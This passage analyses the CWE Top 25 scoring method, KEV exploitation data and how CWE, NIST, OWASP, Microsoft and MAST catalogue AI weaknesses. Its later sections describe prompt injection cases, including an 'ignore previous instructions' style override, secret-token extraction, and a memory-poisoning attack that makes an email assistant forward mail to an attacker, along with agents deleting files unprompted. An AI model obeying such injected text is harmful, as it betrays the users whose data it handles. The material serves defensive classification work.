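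| 11 | CWE-120, Classic Buffer Overflow | 6.96 | None |
| 14 | CWE-121, Stack-based Buffer Overflow | 5.75 | None |
| 16 | CWE-122, Heap-based Buffer Overflow | 5.21 | None |
| 19 | CWE-284, Improper Access Control | 4.07 | None |

Cross-site scripting almost certainly has the highest count, which would make its frequency 1 and its severity 0.60. Another weakness would then need at least about 60% as many cases to overtake it, even if every case had a CVSS score of 10.

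Small differences decide the order further down the list, where places 17 to 20 lie within 0.13 points of one another. CWE-284 scored 4.07 points from 508 mappings, and at that rate 0.13 points equals about sixteen vulnerabilities in a dataset of 39,080. A company therefore has little reason to treat a weakness ranked 17th differently from one ranked 20th.

#### Buffer overflows and privilege management

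Out-of-bounds writes fell from second place to fifth, probably mostly because the conversion ended. MITRE had been counting heap-based overflows (CWE-122), and presumably stack-based ones (CWE-121), as out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787). The scores of the three entries add up to 23.64, which would have put a combined entry third, well ahead of cross-site request forgery. The sum slightly overstates the combined score, because a vulnerability with two of the labels would count only once.

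CWE-120 also overlaps these entries, and adding its score brings the total to 30.60, enough for second place. MITRE says all four unranked entries were missing from earlier lists because of how it used to calculate the ranking. This explanation is less convincing for CWE-120, which is in the simplified view and could have kept its own number. Part of its score may also come from analysts who chose the entry because of its name.

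CWE-269, "Improper Privilege Management", dropped off the list. It had only 219 cases, but would have had 633 if its children's cases had been included. One child, CWE-250, accounted for 88 of the difference. MITRE thinks the larger number would probably have kept CWE-269 on the list, and a rough calculation supports this. If its vulnerabilities are about as severe as those under CWE-284, 219 cases would score about 1.8 points and 633 about 5.1. The entry in 25th place scored 2.54, and 5.1 would have been enough for roughly 17th place. The disappearance of CWE-269 is therefore not evidence that programmers have become better at managing privileges.

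MITRE stopped adding the heap overflows to CWE-787, which may also have helped other weaknesses rise. Missing authorization (CWE-862) rose from ninth place to fourth, and it passed CWE-787 partly because of this change. @IT interprets the rise as a sign of growing risk, which may be correct.

#### The next list

The latest list is the 2025 edition, which MITRE published in December 2025. MITRE's news page for 2026, last updated on 28 October, has no announcement of a newer one, and the ranking's home page, *CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), shows the 2025 edition.

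The next ranking may be hard to compare with the 2025 one. NIST is analysing fewer vulnerabilities, so MITRE will have to rely more on CNAs for both CWE entries and severity scores. The 2025 rules would exclude a vulnerability if its CNA scores it only under CVSS 4.0 and nobody adds a score under an older version.

### Frequency and severity

The formula gives frequency and severity equal weight, but in practice frequency determines almost the whole ranking. Galhardo, Mell and colleagues tested this in *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2020), using 17,308 vulnerabilities from 2019 that NVD analysts had mapped to the 124 entries then in the simplified view. The researchers, most of them at NIST, ranked the entries by MITRE's formula, by frequency alone and by severity alone, and compared the lists at every length from 1 to 124.

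Ranking by the formula and ranking by frequency alone produced lists that never differed by more than three entries, and their top 20s contained the same weaknesses. Ranking by severity alone produced lists that differed from the formula's by up to 23 entries, and only one of the ten most severe weaknesses reached the formula's top 20. In every variation the researchers tried, the score's correlation with frequency was at least 0.97 and its correlation with severity was at most 0.25.

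This happens because counts vary much more than average severities. A few weaknesses have over a thousand cases, while most have very few, so nearly all the counts fall near 0 when scaled from 0 to 1. In the worked example, B is 1.75 times as severe as A on the normalised scale, but A is five times as frequent as B.

Galhardo and colleagues also identified a smaller error. MITRE compares each weakness's average CVSS score with the highest and lowest scores of individual vulnerabilities. Averages rarely come close to those extremes, so the severity values cover only part of the scale from 0 to 1 and influence the ranking even less.

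#### The alternative metric

The researchers proposed using the logarithm of the logarithm of each count, and comparing averages only with other averages:

```
frequency = ln(ln(count)) / ln(ln(highest count))
severity  = (mean CVSS − lowest mean) / (highest mean − lowest mean)
score     = frequency × severity × 100
```

A logarithm reduces the gap between large numbers, so going from 100 cases to 1,000 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. With one logarithm, the most common weaknesses were still too far ahead for the researchers' purpose, so they applied a second. An entry with fewer than three cases gets a frequency of 0.

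The effect is large. Applying only the new frequency to the worked example, with the old severity values, gives these scores:

| Weakness | Count | Mean CVSS | MITRE's formula | With the double logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,001 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 1,401 | 9 | 17.5 | 79.5 |
| C | 71 | 9.6 | 0.95 | 63.2 |

A goes from first place to last. It has almost a hundred times as many cases as C, but its frequency score is now only 1.5 times as high. A company that could eliminate only one of the two might reasonably rather prevent 7,001 moderately severe vulnerabilities than 71 very severe ones, so the new formula may overcorrect by giving frequency too little weight.

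It also behaves differently when MITRE splits an entry. Splitting A in two raises B's score only from 79.5 to 82.5, but doubles it under MITRE's formula. If MITRE split B instead, each half would score about 75, so one finely split weakness could take up several places on the list.

Galhardo and colleagues accounted for CWE's levels of abstraction by producing two lists, one for Pillars and Classes and one for more specific entries. They also counted each entry's cases towards its parents, following the approach in *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types*.

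On the specific list, SQL injection came first. CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", occurs when a program rebuilds an object from data that an attacker may have altered. It came second despite having only 83 cases, because their mean CVSS score was 9.01. Cross-site scripting had the most cases, 1,571, but its mean CVSS score of 5.83 kept it out of the top 20.

CWE-913, the second parent of code injection, ranked first on the general list. Analysts had mapped only three vulnerabilities directly to it and the other 185 to its descendants. CWE-20 ranked thirteenth, even though it and its descendants had 3,960 cases.

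These lists are not directly comparable with MITRE's published 2019 ranking, although the paper compares them. The paper reports 1,048 cases for CWE-119 and 1,571 for cross-site scripting. With those counts, CWE-119 could have scored no more than about 67 under MITRE's formula, but MITRE gave it 75.56. MITRE must have used different data, so the formula cannot explain all the differences. The tests of list length and correlation avoid this problem because they apply both formulas to the same vulnerabilities.

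#### MITRE's defence

MITRE tried an experimental version of the NIST researchers' metric in 2022 and agreed that the criticism applied to that year's list. Cross-site scripting ranked second, even though its mean CVSS of 5.73 was the lowest among the Top 25 and the weaknesses ranked just below them. Several weaknesses fell more than ten places under the experimental metric. MITRE now lists its method's bias toward frequency as a known limitation, but it kept the formula for 2025.

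MITRE defends its formula by arguing that a rare weakness should not rank highly, however severe, because developers are not making that mistake. This is a fair objection to a metric that gives C a score of 63.2. MITRE also argues that a common weakness with little impact should not rank highly, but its own formula seems to contradict this, since cross-site scripting has ranked first or second despite its low average severity.

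A better defence would be that the formula measures total severity, which is what someone would want to reduce to limit overall harm. A category with many more cases will usually have a higher total. But this defence rests on the doubtful assumptions that CVSS points are equal units of harm and that a vulnerability in a product with a hundred users matters as much as one in a product with a hundred million.

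Galhardo and colleagues concede that there is no independent standard for judging how best to combine frequency with severity, or whether CVSS scores are correct. The choice of how to combine them therefore depends on the purpose of the list. A government trying to reduce the number of incidents may prefer a total, while a hospital that could not tolerate one serious breach may care more about average severity.

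### What the counts leave out

Changing the formula would not correct biases in the vulnerability records. MITRE points out that a web application may have dozens of cross-site scripting flaws but only one weak login system, even though the weak login could compromise the whole application. A count of vulnerabilities therefore favours coding errors that programmers repeat over design errors they make once.

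MITRE suggests counting the share of products with at least one case of a weakness. An application with forty cross-site scripting flaws and one weak login would then count once toward each type of weakness. This would also reduce the influence of researchers who search one product thoroughly.

Other biases come from who publishes vulnerabilities and how they look for them. If a large vendor writes mainly in C, mistakes common in C will rank higher. Fuzzers are good at finding memory errors, so those may be overrepresented too. Flaws in online services and internal software usually get no CVE number.

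The ranking also leaves out published vulnerabilities whose weakness nobody can identify, including at least 2,507 among the records from 2020 and 2021. These omissions are unlikely to affect all weaknesses equally.

### The weaknesses that attackers exploit

The Top 25 formula does not consider whether attackers have exploited a vulnerability. Publishers of CVE Records do not have to report exploitation (MITRE, 2025), so MITRE publishes a separate list based on the KEV catalog. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* (2026) describes the latest list, which applies the same formula to the 182 vulnerabilities that CNAs published between June 2024 and June 2025 and that were in the catalog by 15 January 2026.

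| KEV rank | Weakness | KEV vulnerabilities | Top 25 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CWE-78, OS Command Injection | 20 | 9 |
| 2 | CWE-416, Use After Free | 14 | 7 |
| 3 | CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | CWE-306, Missing Authentication for Critical Function | 11 | 21 |
| 5 | CWE-502, Deserialization of Untrusted Data | 11 | 15 |
| 6 | CWE-22, Path Traversal | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | CWE-94, Code Injection | 7 | 10 |
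| 8 | CWE-288, Authentication Bypass Using an Alternate Path or Channel | 6 | Not in the Top 25 |
| 9 | CWE-122, Heap-based Buffer Overflow | 6 | 16 |
| 10 | CWE-79, Cross-site Scripting | 7 | 1 |

The figure for CWE-288 follows from MITRE's total of 104 mappings for the ten entries. Cross-site scripting ranks below two weaknesses with fewer cases, so severity can decide the order when the counts are close. In the full Top 25 data, counts near the top are seldom close enough for this to happen.

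The differences for CWE-306 (missing authentication) and CWE-502 (deserialization of untrusted data) are probably the most useful. Both weaknesses rank far down the Top 25 but near the top of the KEV list. A company that worked through the Top 25 in order would reach missing authentication 21st, even though attackers have often exploited it.

Other differences are less reliable because the counts are small. SQL injection had four KEV vulnerabilities and could have entered the top ten with two or three more. MITRE ended the list at ten because a single vulnerability can change the order below that point.

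The evidence is stronger that cross-site request forgery and missing authorization differ from the other leading weaknesses, because they ranked third and fourth in the Top 25 but had no KEV vulnerabilities. The lack of KEV vulnerabilities may partly reflect which attacks defenders can detect. In a request forgery attack, the victim may receive the malicious link outside the affected organisation's network. The target application then receives a well-formed request from a user with the right permissions, so MITRE thinks monitoring may miss the attack.

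Seven of the 25 main-list entries had no KEV vulnerabilities, and Jarzombek asked MITRE why they were included. The simplest explanation is that they were common or severe enough to rank, since the formula measures only frequency and severity. The question is understandable because CISA's release notice, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), presented the list as the most critical weaknesses that "adversaries exploit", a description the KEV data do not support for those seven.

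MITRE's calculation also excludes KEV entries published before June 2024, so it provides little information about which old weaknesses attackers still exploit. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that 94 of the vulnerabilities CISA added to the KEV list in 2025 had been public since 2024 or earlier, including a Microsoft Office flaw with a CVE number from 2007.

It is unclear whether the NIST researchers' metric would predict exploitation better. Six of the first ten weaknesses in the 2025 Top 25 are also in the KEV top ten, compared with five of the first ten on the researchers' list of specific entries. But their list used 2019 data. A fair test would apply both formulas to the same year's vulnerabilities and check which weaknesses attackers exploited the following year.

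### CISA's vulnerability review

In August 2026, CISA published a review of vulnerabilities from fiscal years 2024 and 2025. An announcement in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, a bulletin for credit union supervisors, describes the review as a baseline for the period before AI-enabled vulnerability discovery becomes more widespread.

Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that the review attributed most compromises in the period to opportunistic criminals who searched the internet for known vulnerabilities. Injection, poor input validation, memory errors, path traversal and faulty access control were among the weaknesses behind a disproportionate share of exploitation. These are broadly the same kinds of mistake as in the KEV top ten.

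The review's best-known figure is 41.5%, but press accounts disagree about what it measures:

| Account | What the 41.5% of exploited vulnerabilities have in common |
|---|---|
| Help Net Security | They map to "stubborn" weaknesses, which have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019 |
| Lagonsin | They map to categories that a report nearly two decades ago described as "unforgivable" |

Help Net Security is more likely to be right, because it defines the two terms separately and gives a different figure for unforgivable weaknesses, reporting that three of today's ten most common CWE entries would have qualified. MITRE introduced the term "unforgivable" in 2007 for flaws that result from a well-documented mistake and are obvious to attack and trivial to exploit. SC Media's shorter *CISA urges software vendors to adopt secure by design practices* states only that some of the exploited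 flaws were already on record as unforgivable in 2007, which fits either reading. CISA's review is a better source than the press for the definition of the 41.5%.

The 41.5% figure counts exploited vulnerabilities that came from stubborn weaknesses, not unforgivable mistakes, so it is not good evidence that software makers neglect basic precautions. A stubborn weakness may be hard to eliminate. Removing memory errors, for instance, often means rewriting large C or C++ programs in another language, which can take years.

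The 41.5% figure would also depend, as the Top 25 does, on how finely MITRE counts weaknesses. CWE-122 had no rank before 2025, so it would not qualify as stubborn if CISA judged each entry separately. An exploited heap overflow would then count towards the figure if an analyst labelled it CWE-787, but not if they chose the more specific CWE-122.

CISA also warns that many exploited vulnerabilities involve several categories of weakness, and it advises developers to prioritize weaknesses that attackers commonly exploit together. The Top 25 helps little with this, because MITRE's formula counts each weakness in a chain as if it had occurred alone.

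## How CWE and other catalogues classify AI failures

MITRE added a view for artificial intelligence, CWE-1448, to version 4.20 of the list in April 2026. According to MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, the view collects weaknesses that are unique to or common in products with AI or machine learning. It includes 17 of the 944 weaknesses then on the list. Four are specific to AI, and the other thirteen are ordinary software weaknesses.

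### The four AI entries

| Entry | Level | The mistake in plain words | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039, Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations | Class | A system that recognises images, sounds or similar data does not cope with inputs that someone has altered to fool it | Before July 2024 |
| CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output | Base | The product does not properly check a model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | July 2024 |
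| CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting | Base | The product builds prompts in a way that lets a large language model (LLM) confuse outside text with the developer's instructions | November 2024 |
| CWE-1434, Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters | Base | The product runs a model with settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs | September 2025 |

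An AI Working Group of experts from industry and government reviews proposals for such entries. Alie Fordyce and Kate Farris describe the process in a post for Cisco, whose subsidiary Robust Intelligence helped lead the group. Members discuss whether a submission is within CWE's scope, then write it up in CWE's format for MITRE to publish. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted CWE-1427 in June 2024, and MITRE published it about five months later, in November.

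Two of the four entries are hard to apply consistently. CWE-1434 concerns settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The definition requires an "unacceptably high rate" of bad outputs but gives no threshold. A setting that suits a program for writing poems could be dangerous in one that summarises medical records, so an analyst has to know what the product is for.

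CWE-1039 covers cases such as stickers that cause a car's vision system to misread a road sign. The weakness is the failure to detect or handle the altered sign, but no known method handles every possible alteration, so an analyst has to decide how much resistance a product should have had. For SQL injection, the analyst only has to check whether the programmer kept the command separate from the user's text.

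### Ordinary weaknesses in AI products

The thirteen general weaknesses include path traversal, cross-site scripting, missing authorization, unnecessary privileges and several forms of injection. Five of them were in the top ten of the 2025 CWE Top 25. The path traversal in Ollama is typical, since Ollama runs language models but the flaw was in how it built a file name. Deserialization of untrusted data is also common, because some file formats for AI models store Python objects that can run code when a program loads them.

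SQL injection is missing from the view, although it is an obvious risk for a chatbot that turns questions into database queries. According to Cisco, MITRE added AI-related examples to the SQL injection entry in July 2024. The view contains only the weaknesses MITRE's editors selected, so a developer who used it as a complete checklist would miss SQL injection.

The two groupings in the view also overlap. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* contains all four AI entries. Three of them, CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434, are also in *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, which is for weaknesses that often appear in products without AI. CWE-1427 cannot fit that description, because it concerns how prompts are built, and a product without a language model has no prompts. The double listing looks like a mistake, or perhaps a convenience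 for people who open only one grouping. Because of it, adding up the two groupings gives 20 weaknesses instead of 17.

### What CWE 5.0 changed

Version 5.0 relabelled the view's two categories as groupings. MITRE also added nine groupings in that release, but all belong to a view for a Python coding guide, so none divides the AI weaknesses further.

The new data format, Schema 8.0, makes a more useful change for AI by adding a field for stages of development that ordinary software does not go through. Older entries had no such field. In version 4.19.1 of CWE-1427, MITRE warned that the weakness could arise if a model's training did not account for malicious inputs, but had to file this under "Implementation", the stage at which programmers write code. In CWE-1426, it put advice about choosing good and bad training examples under "Build and Compilation". Someone searching the data for problems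 introduced during training would have found neither.

Editors can now attach an AI stage to the way a weakness enters a product, to a detection method or to a mitigation. In draft test data from before the release, MITRE (2026) used "Prompting" as an example of an AI stage, alongside the ordinary stage "Architecture and Design", and warned that the stages might change. A single way of introducing a weakness can also have several stages. This suits prompt injection, because the model's training, the product's design and the prompt's wording may all contribute.

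A stage is extra information about an entry and does not affect its place in the hierarchy. An editor can therefore list every plausible stage instead of choosing one, which avoids the difficulty Christey saw in classifying by stage. But the field does not help an analyst find out when a particular flaw entered the system. If a model leaks personal details, its maker may not know whether the cause was the training data, later adjustments or the prompt.

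### Attacks and underlying weaknesses

In a Research Gap note attached to the view and to both groupings, MITRE admits that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses that make them possible. Researchers have studied attacks and the design of AI systems much more than root causes, and the projects that look for weaknesses are at an early stage.

Fordyce and Farris wrote for Cisco that control and data are generally not distinct in AI systems, which makes weaknesses harder to identify. Control is whatever determines what a program does, and data is what the program works on. MITRE replies in the note that the difference may not be as deep as AI researchers think. CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, regardless of whether that behaviour comes from the design, the code, a setting or the training data.

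This is a good reason to include AI in the list, but it does not solve the problem of identifying root causes. A programmer who finds a buffer overflow can usually point to the lines that need changing, but an engineer who finds that a model gives away passwords when a user asks in verse may be unable to trace this insecure behaviour to particular training examples. Several models could behave this way for different reasons, and a single entry for the behaviour would hide those differences.

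MITRE adds that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities concern ordinary weaknesses. This is probably true, but partly because of what people report. Many reports concern published software that uses AI components, where researchers can read the code and a maintainer can publish a fix with a CVE number. A model's tendency to obey malicious text is rarely fixed in a particular version. The reports are therefore better evidence about the software around models than about the models themselves.

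#### The argument that AI systems are software

To support its view, MITRE cites *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), which Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring wrote for CISA. They argue that AI is a type of software system and that its makers should follow the same security practices as other software makers, such as designing for security from the start and assigning CVE numbers to vulnerabilities. Spring also gave a talk titled "AI Systems Are Software Systems" at VulnCon in 2026.

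The argument is partly about responsibility. If AI were a separate field with its own rules, a company might claim that the usual obligations to report and repair flaws did not apply to its model. The argument is also practical, because companies already have teams, tools and contracts built around CVE and CWE, and a new system would take years to become as widely used.

Lai and Spring compare adversarial inputs with improper input validation (CWE-20) and with tricks for evading network defences, but say that the cases differ in practice even though the ideas are similar. They do not claim that existing CWE entries fit every AI flaw. Even if AI systems are software, some of their weaknesses may need new entries, as chip weaknesses did. An AI failure is also not necessarily a security weakness. For example, a chatbot that invents a court case may harm a lawyer when no attacker is involved.

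### Where prompt injection belongs

Prompt injection is the best-known attack on language models and a good test of how well CWE's hierarchy extends to them. MITRE's *CWE-1427* places the weakness under CWE-77, "Command Injection", in the main hierarchy. It gives the example of a web page that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries. The program builds its prompt from whatever the user types:

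```
prompt = "Explain the difference between {} and {}".format(arg1, arg2)
```

If the user enters CWE-77 and CWE-78, the chatbot explains the two entries. If the user adds, after the second number, an instruction to ignore everything before it and write a pirate poem about parrots, the chatbot may explain the entries and also write the poem.

#### The case for command injection

The parent entry, CWE-77, covers products that build a command partly from outside text and fail to neutralise elements that could change the command when another component receives it. In the example, the prompt is the command and the chatbot is the other component. The programmer made much the same mistake as the programmer of the search form in the first section, who also assumed users would enter only names of things.

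| | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the product builds | A database query | A prompt |
| What interprets it | The database server | A language model |
| What lets outside text change the command | Special elements, such as a quotation mark | Any wording that the model follows as an instruction |
| How to keep command and text apart | Parameterised queries | No fully reliable method inside the model |

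Grouping prompt injection with other injection weaknesses is useful because the consequences are often the same too. One vulnerability listed under CWE-1427 affects a library that uses a language model to write SQL queries and then displays the results as a chart. An attacker could change the prompt to make the library run the attacker's Python code instead of the code for the chart. MITRE records this as a chain from prompt injection to code injection (CWE-94). The developer could break the chain at the second step by running the model's code in a sandbox, even if the prompt remained open to attack.

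#### The objection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) criticised the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). Parameterised queries make a database treat a piece of text strictly as data. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as one sequence and predicts what should come next. It has no firm boundary between instructions and data, so developers cannot enforce one by rewriting the prompt. The NCSC warns that people who think of prompt injection as another kind of SQL injection may expect a complete fix that does not exist.

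The bottom two rows of the table support this objection. CWE-77 depends on special elements, such as a semicolon that ends one command and begins another. MITRE left the phrase "special elements" out of the name of CWE-1427, presumably because an ordinary English sentence can be enough for an attack. A program can find and disable semicolons, but it can't reliably do the same for every sentence that might change a model's behavior.

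MITRE's entry is inconsistent about the cause of this weakness. The short definition attributes it to how the product constructs its prompts. The longer description says that models treat all instructions as legitimate and often have no way to recognise malicious ones. If the longer description is right, constructing the prompt more carefully can reduce the risk but not remove the weakness. MITRE nevertheless rates sanitising the input as highly effective, and separating instructions from user input more clearly within the prompt as only moderately effective.

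The fixes in the entry's two examples do not settle whether the root cause is missing input validation or injection. For the page about CWE entries, MITRE suggests accepting only "CWE-" followed by a number, which works well only because the valid inputs are so limited. By the test used earlier for input validation and injection, the root cause here is the missing check, since the program would be safe if it accepted all valid input and nothing else. A program that summarises emails would still be unsafe under that condition, because any email is valid, including one with instructions for the model.

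In the other example, a joke-telling program has a secret token in its instructions, and a user gets it to reveal the token. MITRE adds instructions to refuse such requests and says this significantly reduces the risk. But the corrected prompt also leaves out the line containing the token, so the example cannot show that the new instructions work. MITRE also suggests designing the program so that the model never receives the secret, which is more convincing.

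#### A boundary outside the model

Developers may be able to create the missing boundary in the rest of the product. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which one language model reads only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and other untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that the data should not influence. A malicious email could still make the second model write a false summary, but it could not add a new step to the program.

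This supports MITRE's decision to treat prompt injection as a weakness of the product and not only of the model. The NCSC similarly advises developers to rely on ordinary software to limit what a system can do after a successful attack. It compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that lets an outsider misuse its powers.

CWE already has an entry for confused deputies, CWE-441. Since an entry can have two parents, MITRE could keep CWE-1427 under command injection and also place it under CWE-441. The command injection link would lead developers to examine how the product builds its prompts, and the CWE-441 link would lead them to examine what the model can do. Developers of any product that has to accept free text should probably start with what the model can do.

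#### Direct and indirect injection

In its mapping notes for CWE-1427, MITRE warns that the root cause may be a different weakness if the attack is a jailbreak (getting a model to break its own rules) or if the malicious text comes from a third party that the product should not have trusted. The second case, indirect prompt injection, includes hidden instructions on a web page that a model reads for the user. MITRE does not name the entries to use instead, and its longer description of CWE-1427 treats outside sources such as Wikipedia as a possible origin of the same weakness. Careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether indirect injection belongs under CWE-1427.

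MITRE lists "prompt injection" only as an alternate term and describes it as attack-oriented, because an attacker might modify a prompt by exploiting this weakness or another one. In Schema 8.0, editors can mark such a term with a role, and MITRE's draft test data include the role "Attack-Focused". Software that helps analysts choose entries could use this mark to warn them that the name of an attack is not enough to identify the weakness.

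### Why MITRE discourages CWE-1426

CWE-1426, which concerns checking the output of generative AI, is a Base entry, the kind MITRE usually prefers analysts to use. But in CWE version 4.17, MITRE labels it Discouraged because people often misinterpret it and because the entry may change substantially as researchers learn more.

The entry's history explains the first reason. Members of the working group wrote it in June and July 2024, and MITRE decided to publish it quickly and improve it later. This gave developers early guidance, but any vulnerabilities mapped to the entry might have needed new labels after a revision, a problem the Discouraged label limits.

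The second reason is that the definition is too broad. A model's output can break a security policy with a malicious script, a content policy with an insult, or a privacy policy with someone's address, and these problems need very different repairs. MITRE placed the entry directly under the Pillar CWE-707, "Improper Neutralization", although checking whether an answer is insulting has little to do with neutralising it.

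MITRE suggests looking for a better-known root cause first:

- If the product passes the model's output to something that runs code, the analyst should use CWE-94, "Code Injection".
- If the product should have encoded the output, for example before putting it on a web page, the analyst should use CWE-116, "Improper Encoding or Escaping of Output".
- For most prompt injection, MITRE suggests CWE-77, "Command Injection".

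The last suggestion was already out of date in version 4.17, because MITRE had published the more specific CWE-1427 in the previous version and allowed analysts to use it. An analyst who followed the advice under CWE-1426 would have chosen a Class even though a suitable Base existed.

MITRE compares many such cases to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores an attacker's text safely at first and later pastes it into a query. A programmer may trust text from the program's own database and forget to treat it as outside input, and may make the same mistake with text from a model. The entry's only real example is a program that checked what users typed but displayed ChatGPT's answers on a web page without making them safe, which led to cross-site scripting. The developer could have learned what to fix from the older entry for cross-site scripting, CWE-79, alone.

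### Catalogues of attacks

Other catalogues classify attacks instead of weaknesses. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), which began in 2020 and received new data in July 2026, arranges them by the attacker's tactics. The tactic "AI Model Access", for example, covers attempts to reach a model to study it, develop attacks or feed it data. ATLAS suits a defender who wants to follow an attack from one stage to the next, but a tactic such as gaining access to a model could succeed through many weaknesses.

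The most systematic of these catalogues is NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev and colleagues, 2025). It lists types of attack drawn from published research and classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that classify or predict, the main attacks are evasion (altering an input to get a wrong answer), poisoning (tampering with training data) and attacks on privacy. For generative models, the report covers supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection.

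These dimensions prevent some of the confusion in simpler lists. Indirect prompt injection is a method, while stealing private data and making a system unusable are objectives. The report discusses how the same method can serve each objective, and an analyst can record both the method and the objective. Lindqvist and Jonsson took a similar approach when they classified intrusions by technique and result.

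The NIST report also reveals gaps in CWE. None of the four AI-specific weaknesses covers poisoned training data, even though a developer could fail to check where the data came from. They also don't cover a model that reveals whether a particular person's records were used to train it. CWE's general entries on untrusted sources or information exposure might cover such cases, but they would give an engineer little idea of what to test.

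NIST gives the attacks identifiers, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.022 for evasion, so analysts can refer to them by number, as they do with CWE entries. It is not known whether independent analysts would classify the same attacks in the same way, because NIST did not test this. Such consistency matters less in a guide to research than in a database.

### The OWASP lists

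OWASP, the organisation behind the lists of web application risks, has published lists of ten risks for language models since 2023. Volunteers choose the items. For the first edition, they wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting. The list therefore depends on expert judgement, as the first CWE Top 25 did.

The 2025 edition mixes several kinds of item. "Prompt Injection" is an attack, "Improper Output Handling" is a mistake by the developer, "Misinformation" is something the model produces, and "Sensitive Information Disclosure" is a consequence. One incident could involve all four. The items also overlap, since "System Prompt Leakage" is a kind of information disclosure.

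The overlap between items in the OWASP list would matter to someone counting incidents under each one, because an incident in which prompt injection led to a leak could go under either the attack or the result. It hardly matters to a developer who uses the list to decide what to learn about first, and the list's main purpose is education. OWASP has not published a test of how consistently people assign incidents to the list.

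An OWASP item can differ from a CWE entry with a similar name. For example, OWASP uses "Excessive Agency" for systems with more functions, permissions or freedom to act than they need. In its AI view, MITRE lists the term as an alternate for CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which covers permissions well but freedom to act less well. Suppose an assistant needs permission to delete documents and deletes a hundred of them without asking. The permission was necessary, but the assistant should have had to get confirmation before using it.

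In December 2025, OWASP published a separate 2026 list for agents, which are AI systems that can use tools and take actions. According to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025), the list includes "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to achieve, as well as memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. The last two are closer to safety problems, because an agent can spread an error or act outside its instructions without an attacker. But "cascading failure" describes how a problem spreads and doesn't identify how it began.

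### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find problems, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. A failure mode is a recurring way a system fails. The team collected failures from its tests of agents, reviewed them with other groups at Microsoft, and interviewed agent developers outside the company.

The taxonomy has 27 failure modes, which the team sorted in two ways. One division separates security from safety, and the other separates problems that are new in agents from older ones that agents make more likely or more serious:

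| | New in agents | Already known |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 6, including agent impersonation | 10, including memory poisoning and incorrect permissions |
| Safety | 4, including organisational knowledge loss | 7, including hallucinations and bias amplification |

"Organisational knowledge loss" means that staff forget how to do work they have handed over to agents. It is hard to imagine a CVE Record for this. Including such problems makes the taxonomy useful to a manager deciding whether to adopt agents, but the 27 modes are different kinds of thing. Incorrect permissions are a mistake in a system's settings, memory poisoning is an attack, a hallucination is a model's behaviour, and lost knowledge is harm to an organisation.

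The division by novelty will also become outdated, since a problem that was new in 2025 will soon be well known. The division between security and safety may be difficult to apply. If an agent deletes the wrong files, that is a security failure if someone tricked the agent and a safety failure if it misunderstood a request, but the records may not show which happened.

The report includes an experiment on one failure mode. The researchers tested an email assistant that could store information in its memory. They sent it a message telling it to remember to forward certain future emails to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 40% of attempts. When the researchers changed the assistant's instructions so that it checked its memory before answering, the rate rose to over 80%. A change intended to make an assistant more helpful can therefore also make it more vulnerable to attack. But the team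 did not publish a test of whether other people could consistently assign failures to the report's 27 failure modes.

### A taxonomy built from failed tasks

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, is the only one of these catalogues with a published agreement score. Cemri and colleagues (2025), most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied systems in which several agents work on a task together, for instance one writing a program and another checking it. MAST classifies failures visible in the trace, the full record of what the agents wrote and did.

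The researchers worked upward from cases, as Christey had for PLOVER. They read more than 150 traces without a fixed list of categories, described the failures they found, and grouped similar ones. This gave them 14 failure modes in three groups:

- Five modes concern the design of the system and its task, such as repeating a completed step or losing the history of the conversation.
- Six concern cooperation between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input.
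- Three concern checking the result, such as stopping too early or checking it incorrectly.

In one trace, an agent managing a phone did not tell the supervising agent what kind of user name a login required. The supervising agent did not ask, and the login failed. These are two separate modes in MAST, withholding information and failing to ask for clarification. Either agent could have prevented the failure, so it would be difficult to name a single root cause.

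To measure agreement, three annotators independently labelled a few traces at a time, discussed their differences and revised the definitions. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.88, which is high, but they had just worked out the definitions together and the number of traces was small. People who had only the written definitions might agree less often. The result is still better evidence of agreement than there is for any of the other AI catalogues.

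The team then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces. Its agreement with the human annotators was good but not perfect, with a kappa of 0.77. Because most labels in the dataset come from the model, labelling errors in the less common failure modes could noticeably change their reported frequency.

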